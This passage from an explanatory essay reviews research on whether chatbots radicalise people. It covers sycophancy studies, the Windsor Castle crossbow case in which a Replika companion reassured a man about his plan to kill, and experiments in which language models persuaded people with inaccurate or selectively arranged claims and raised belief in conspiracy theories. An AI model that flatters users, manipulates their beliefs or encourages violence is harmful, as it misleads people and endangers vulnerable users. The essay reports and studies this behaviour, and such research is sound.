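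A chatbot may not need special instructions to make people more confident in their beliefs. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 557 people tried to discover a hidden rule with a chatbot's help. An unmodified chatbot raised their confidence about as much as one that researchers had told to confirm participants' guesses. However, the task did not involve politics or grievance.

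A chatbot that agrees with its users doesn't always drive them apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people sycophantic AI advice in 30 decision settings. The advice narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions, possibly because they discounted the flattery and learned from the information that came with it. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), a chatbot posed as a supporter of either major American party. It reduced polarisation when it agreed with people while posing as an opponent, or disagreed with them while posing as an ally.

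There is less evidence on companionship and repetition. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying over time* (2026) compares a chatbot that affirms users' views with a neutral one. The effect in its title could leave a lonely user with fewer people to contradict him, but that is not the same as extremism. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that people trust a chatbot more when it is more conversational, even when it is "ridiculously wrong". United Nations University's *The echo chamber in your pocket* describes a loop in which the chatbot confirms a hunch, the user becomes bolder and the chatbot confirms the bolder version. This account is based on a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational person can spiral into false belief, but the model contains no data from real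 people.

The nearest evidence on hostile portrayals comes from a study that tried to reduce hostility. *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* reports that conversations with a chatbot lastingly reduced belief in these theories and made people more favourable towards Jews. The study was supported by ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. If conversation can raise people's opinion of a group, it can probably lower it too, but deliberately making people hate a group to test this would be unethical. For the same reason, no experiment can test whether such hatred leads to violence.

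### The man at Windsor Castle

On Christmas Day 2021, a police officer found 19-year-old Jaswant Singh Chail in the private grounds of Windsor Castle, wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow. Chail said he was there to kill the Queen. He had spent much of December talking to Sarai, an AI companion he had created on the app Replika. He was later sentenced to nine years in custody and five on licence, according to ITV News' *Man who took crossbow onto Windsor Castle grounds to 'kill Queen' jailed* (2023).

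Chail's plan predates his use of the chatbot, which counts against the idea that it radicalised him. According to *Sentencing Remarks of Mr Justice Hilliard* (2023), he conceived the plan in early 2021, mainly to avenge the 1919 massacre at Amritsar. He applied for jobs that might bring him close to the royal family, bought the crossbow on 9 November, and joined Replika on 2 December.

The chatbot may still have strengthened his resolve. When he asked about going after his target earlier than planned, it told him this would be all right. He told a psychiatrist that the prospect of joining Sarai after death was quite a big motive. The psychiatrists disagreed about whether he had been psychotic, and the judge accepted that he was by the day of the offence. But a psychiatrist on each side thought the chatbot might have encouraged him.

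The chatbot seems to have encouraged Chail to kill, but it may also have helped to stop him. Earlier in December it had told him that his purpose was to live. Chail told police that he remembered this in the castle grounds and gave himself up, and the judge accepted this account.

In one case, a companion app reassured a man who had announced a murder plan. This shows that such a response is possible, but not what he would have done without the app, whether such apps make attacks more common, or whether they affect one group more than another.

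### How far a chatbot can move political opinions

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in Britain. Nineteen language models argued for assigned positions on 707 political issues, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers compared these participants with a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

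Conversations shifted opinions by an average of 9.4 points, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed, though their opinions also had more room to shift. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message. A month later, between 36 and 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

Giving the models information about a person's age, gender or politics, so that they could tailor their arguments, added only 0.43 points on average. This result doesn't show whether every group responds equally to the same argument, which a test for vulnerability harm would have to examine.

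Making a large number of factual claims worked best. The researchers estimated that a model optimised for persuasion in every way they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among initial opponents. Its conversations would contain about 22 checkable claims, of which 30 per cent would be inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent in an average conversation. The falsehoods seem to be a by-product, because telling one model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

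Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by misleading people, so a chatbot that persuades people with many unreliable claims is at least close to manipulating them. But Hackenburg and colleagues studied ordinary British political issues, and a nine-point shift on housing policy is far from supporting violence. The participants were also paid, and the researchers doubt that many people would choose to have such demanding conversations outside a survey.

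### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, provide the strongest evidence that conversation can make people less extreme. They asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then replied to that evidence over three rounds, while a control group discussed an unrelated topic with the model. In the results as first published, belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in the other, on a 0–100 scale. In the first experiment, belief after ten days and after two months did not differ significantly from belief straight after the conversation.

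In 2026 the journal *Science* warned readers that Costello, Pennycook and Rand had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding mistake had added stray rows to the published dataset, according to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*. Their corrected data, released in September 2026, cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and belief in conspiracy theories still falls by about 20 per cent. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

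People who rated the theory as extremely important to their view of the world also changed their beliefs, though less than others did. Trust in AI and trust in institutions were the only traits that consistently predicted a larger effect, while age, race, gender and education did not. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, had AI check the claims of 1,802 Republicans who believed that fraud had affected the 2020 election, and the strongest believers changed their minds most. However, *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), with 336 participants, found signs that people with extreme views can become more entrenched when a chatbot contradicts them, a finding it describes as exploratory.

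A conversation with a language model may also protect people against later rumours. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) tested a five-turn chat soon after an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. It reduced conspiracy beliefs by 0.38 standard deviations. After a second attempt two months later, people who had taken part in the chat were half as likely to believe conspiracy theories about the new event. The reduction in belief doesn't seem to depend on people granting machines special authority. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, an experiment with 955 people, found that it also occurred when participants thought the AI was a person.

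### Talking people into them

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested whether the same method can also increase belief in conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans chose one they were unsure about and discussed it with a model that argued either for or against it. The table gives the average change in belief, in points out of 100.

| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
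|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

On average, the models could raise belief in the theory about as much as they could lower it. GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to promote the theory, it mostly argued against the theory instead, which lowered belief by 14 points.

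When GPT-4o had to use accurate claims, its ability to raise belief in the theory fell by about two thirds, and it sometimes ended up arguing against the theory. The remaining effect came largely from true claims, which the model selected and arranged so that they suggested a false conclusion. This is also manipulation, and someone who checked the claims one at a time could easily miss it.

A correction straight after the conversation reversed the effect. In the experiment with safeguards removed, the correction cut belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The researchers had a duty to correct the falsehoods, but as a result nobody knows how long the raised beliefs would last in a person who hears a conspiracy theory from a chatbot at home, where no correction follows.

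People were also more cautious about what they would say publicly. After a model argued against a theory, the share of people willing to post in support of it fell by 23.9 percentage points. When models argued for it, the share rose by at most 8.8 points, which could be due to chance. A change in belief therefore doesn't reliably predict behaviour, even when the behaviour is as easy as posting.

The experiments also provide some evidence on whose beliefs change most easily. People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, in either direction, while frequent users of AI and people with more education changed theirs less. Women's beliefs changed somewhat more than men's, mainly when the model argued against a theory. Politics, religiosity, race and age made no reliable difference. These results give little support to the idea that chatbots make one social group much more open to conspiracy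 theories than another, but trust in AI may differ between groups. The participants were people who were unsure about a theory, and they may not respond as an isolated, angry person would.

### Why radicalisation is so hard to measure

None of these experiments measured radicalisation, which can take years and no ethical researcher would try to cause. The people most at risk may use chatbots heavily because they are lonely or angry, so a simple comparison of heavy users with other people can mislead.

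In a hypothetical country of ten million adults, one million are lonely. Each year, 10 in every 100,000 lonely people become violent extremists, compared with 1 in 100,000 of the other nine million. Half of the lonely people and a tenth of everyone else use a chatbot heavily, but it has no effect on anyone.

| | Heavy users | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| Lonely people | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| New extremists among them | 50 | 50 |
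| People who aren't lonely | 900,000 | 8,100,000 |
| New extremists among them | 9 | 81 |
| Overall rate per 100,000 | 4.2 | 1.5 |

In this example, the chatbot is harmless, but heavy users become extremists at nearly three times the rate of other adults. A newspaper could truthfully report that they make up 14 per cent of the population and 31 per cent of new extremists. Comparing lonely people only with other lonely people would remove the false effect. In real life, a researcher would also have to know about grievances, illness, family and friends.

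Assigning chatbots at random would solve the problem of self-selection, but the outcome is too rare. About 2 people in every 100,000 become extremists each year in this country. Suppose a different chatbot doubled that rate to 4. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting the increase at the usual standard of significance, each group in the trial would need about

7.85 × (0.00002 + 0.00004) / (0.00004 − 0.00002)² ≈ 1.2 million people

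for a year. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments were very large, but at the original rate, a year of following all their participants would turn up one or two extremists.

Searching conversations for signs of radicalisation runs into the same difficulty. Suppose software reads the chats of a million users, 20 of whom are becoming extremists. It catches 99 per cent of those 20 and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

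0.99 × 20 + 0.01 × 999,980 ≈ 10,020 people flagged

Only about one in 500 of the people flagged is a real case. If the chatbot doubled the number of extremists to 40, the total number flagged would rise to about 10,039. Chance can easily change the number of false alarms by 100, so the doubling would be undetectable from the total.

Outside researchers usually can't run even this search because the conversations are private. They tend to see a conversation only after something has gone wrong. Chat logs increasingly turn up as evidence in American courts, according to IBTimes UK's *Private ChatGPT Conversations Are Increasingly Turning Up as Evidence* (2026). Both the court cases and the list of more than 30 known cases leave out people who talked to a chatbot about violence and then did nothing, including anyone the conversation calmed down.

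Researchers can more easily measure the early steps, such as growing certainty or hostility towards a group, because these can change in many people within weeks. A company could give a random sample of willing users a version of its chatbot that agrees with them less, which should lower the risk. It could then compare the change across social groups, as in the test for misinformation. But most people who become more certain of a political opinion never hurt anyone, so such a trial would not show how many attacks, if any, the chatbot had caused or prevented.
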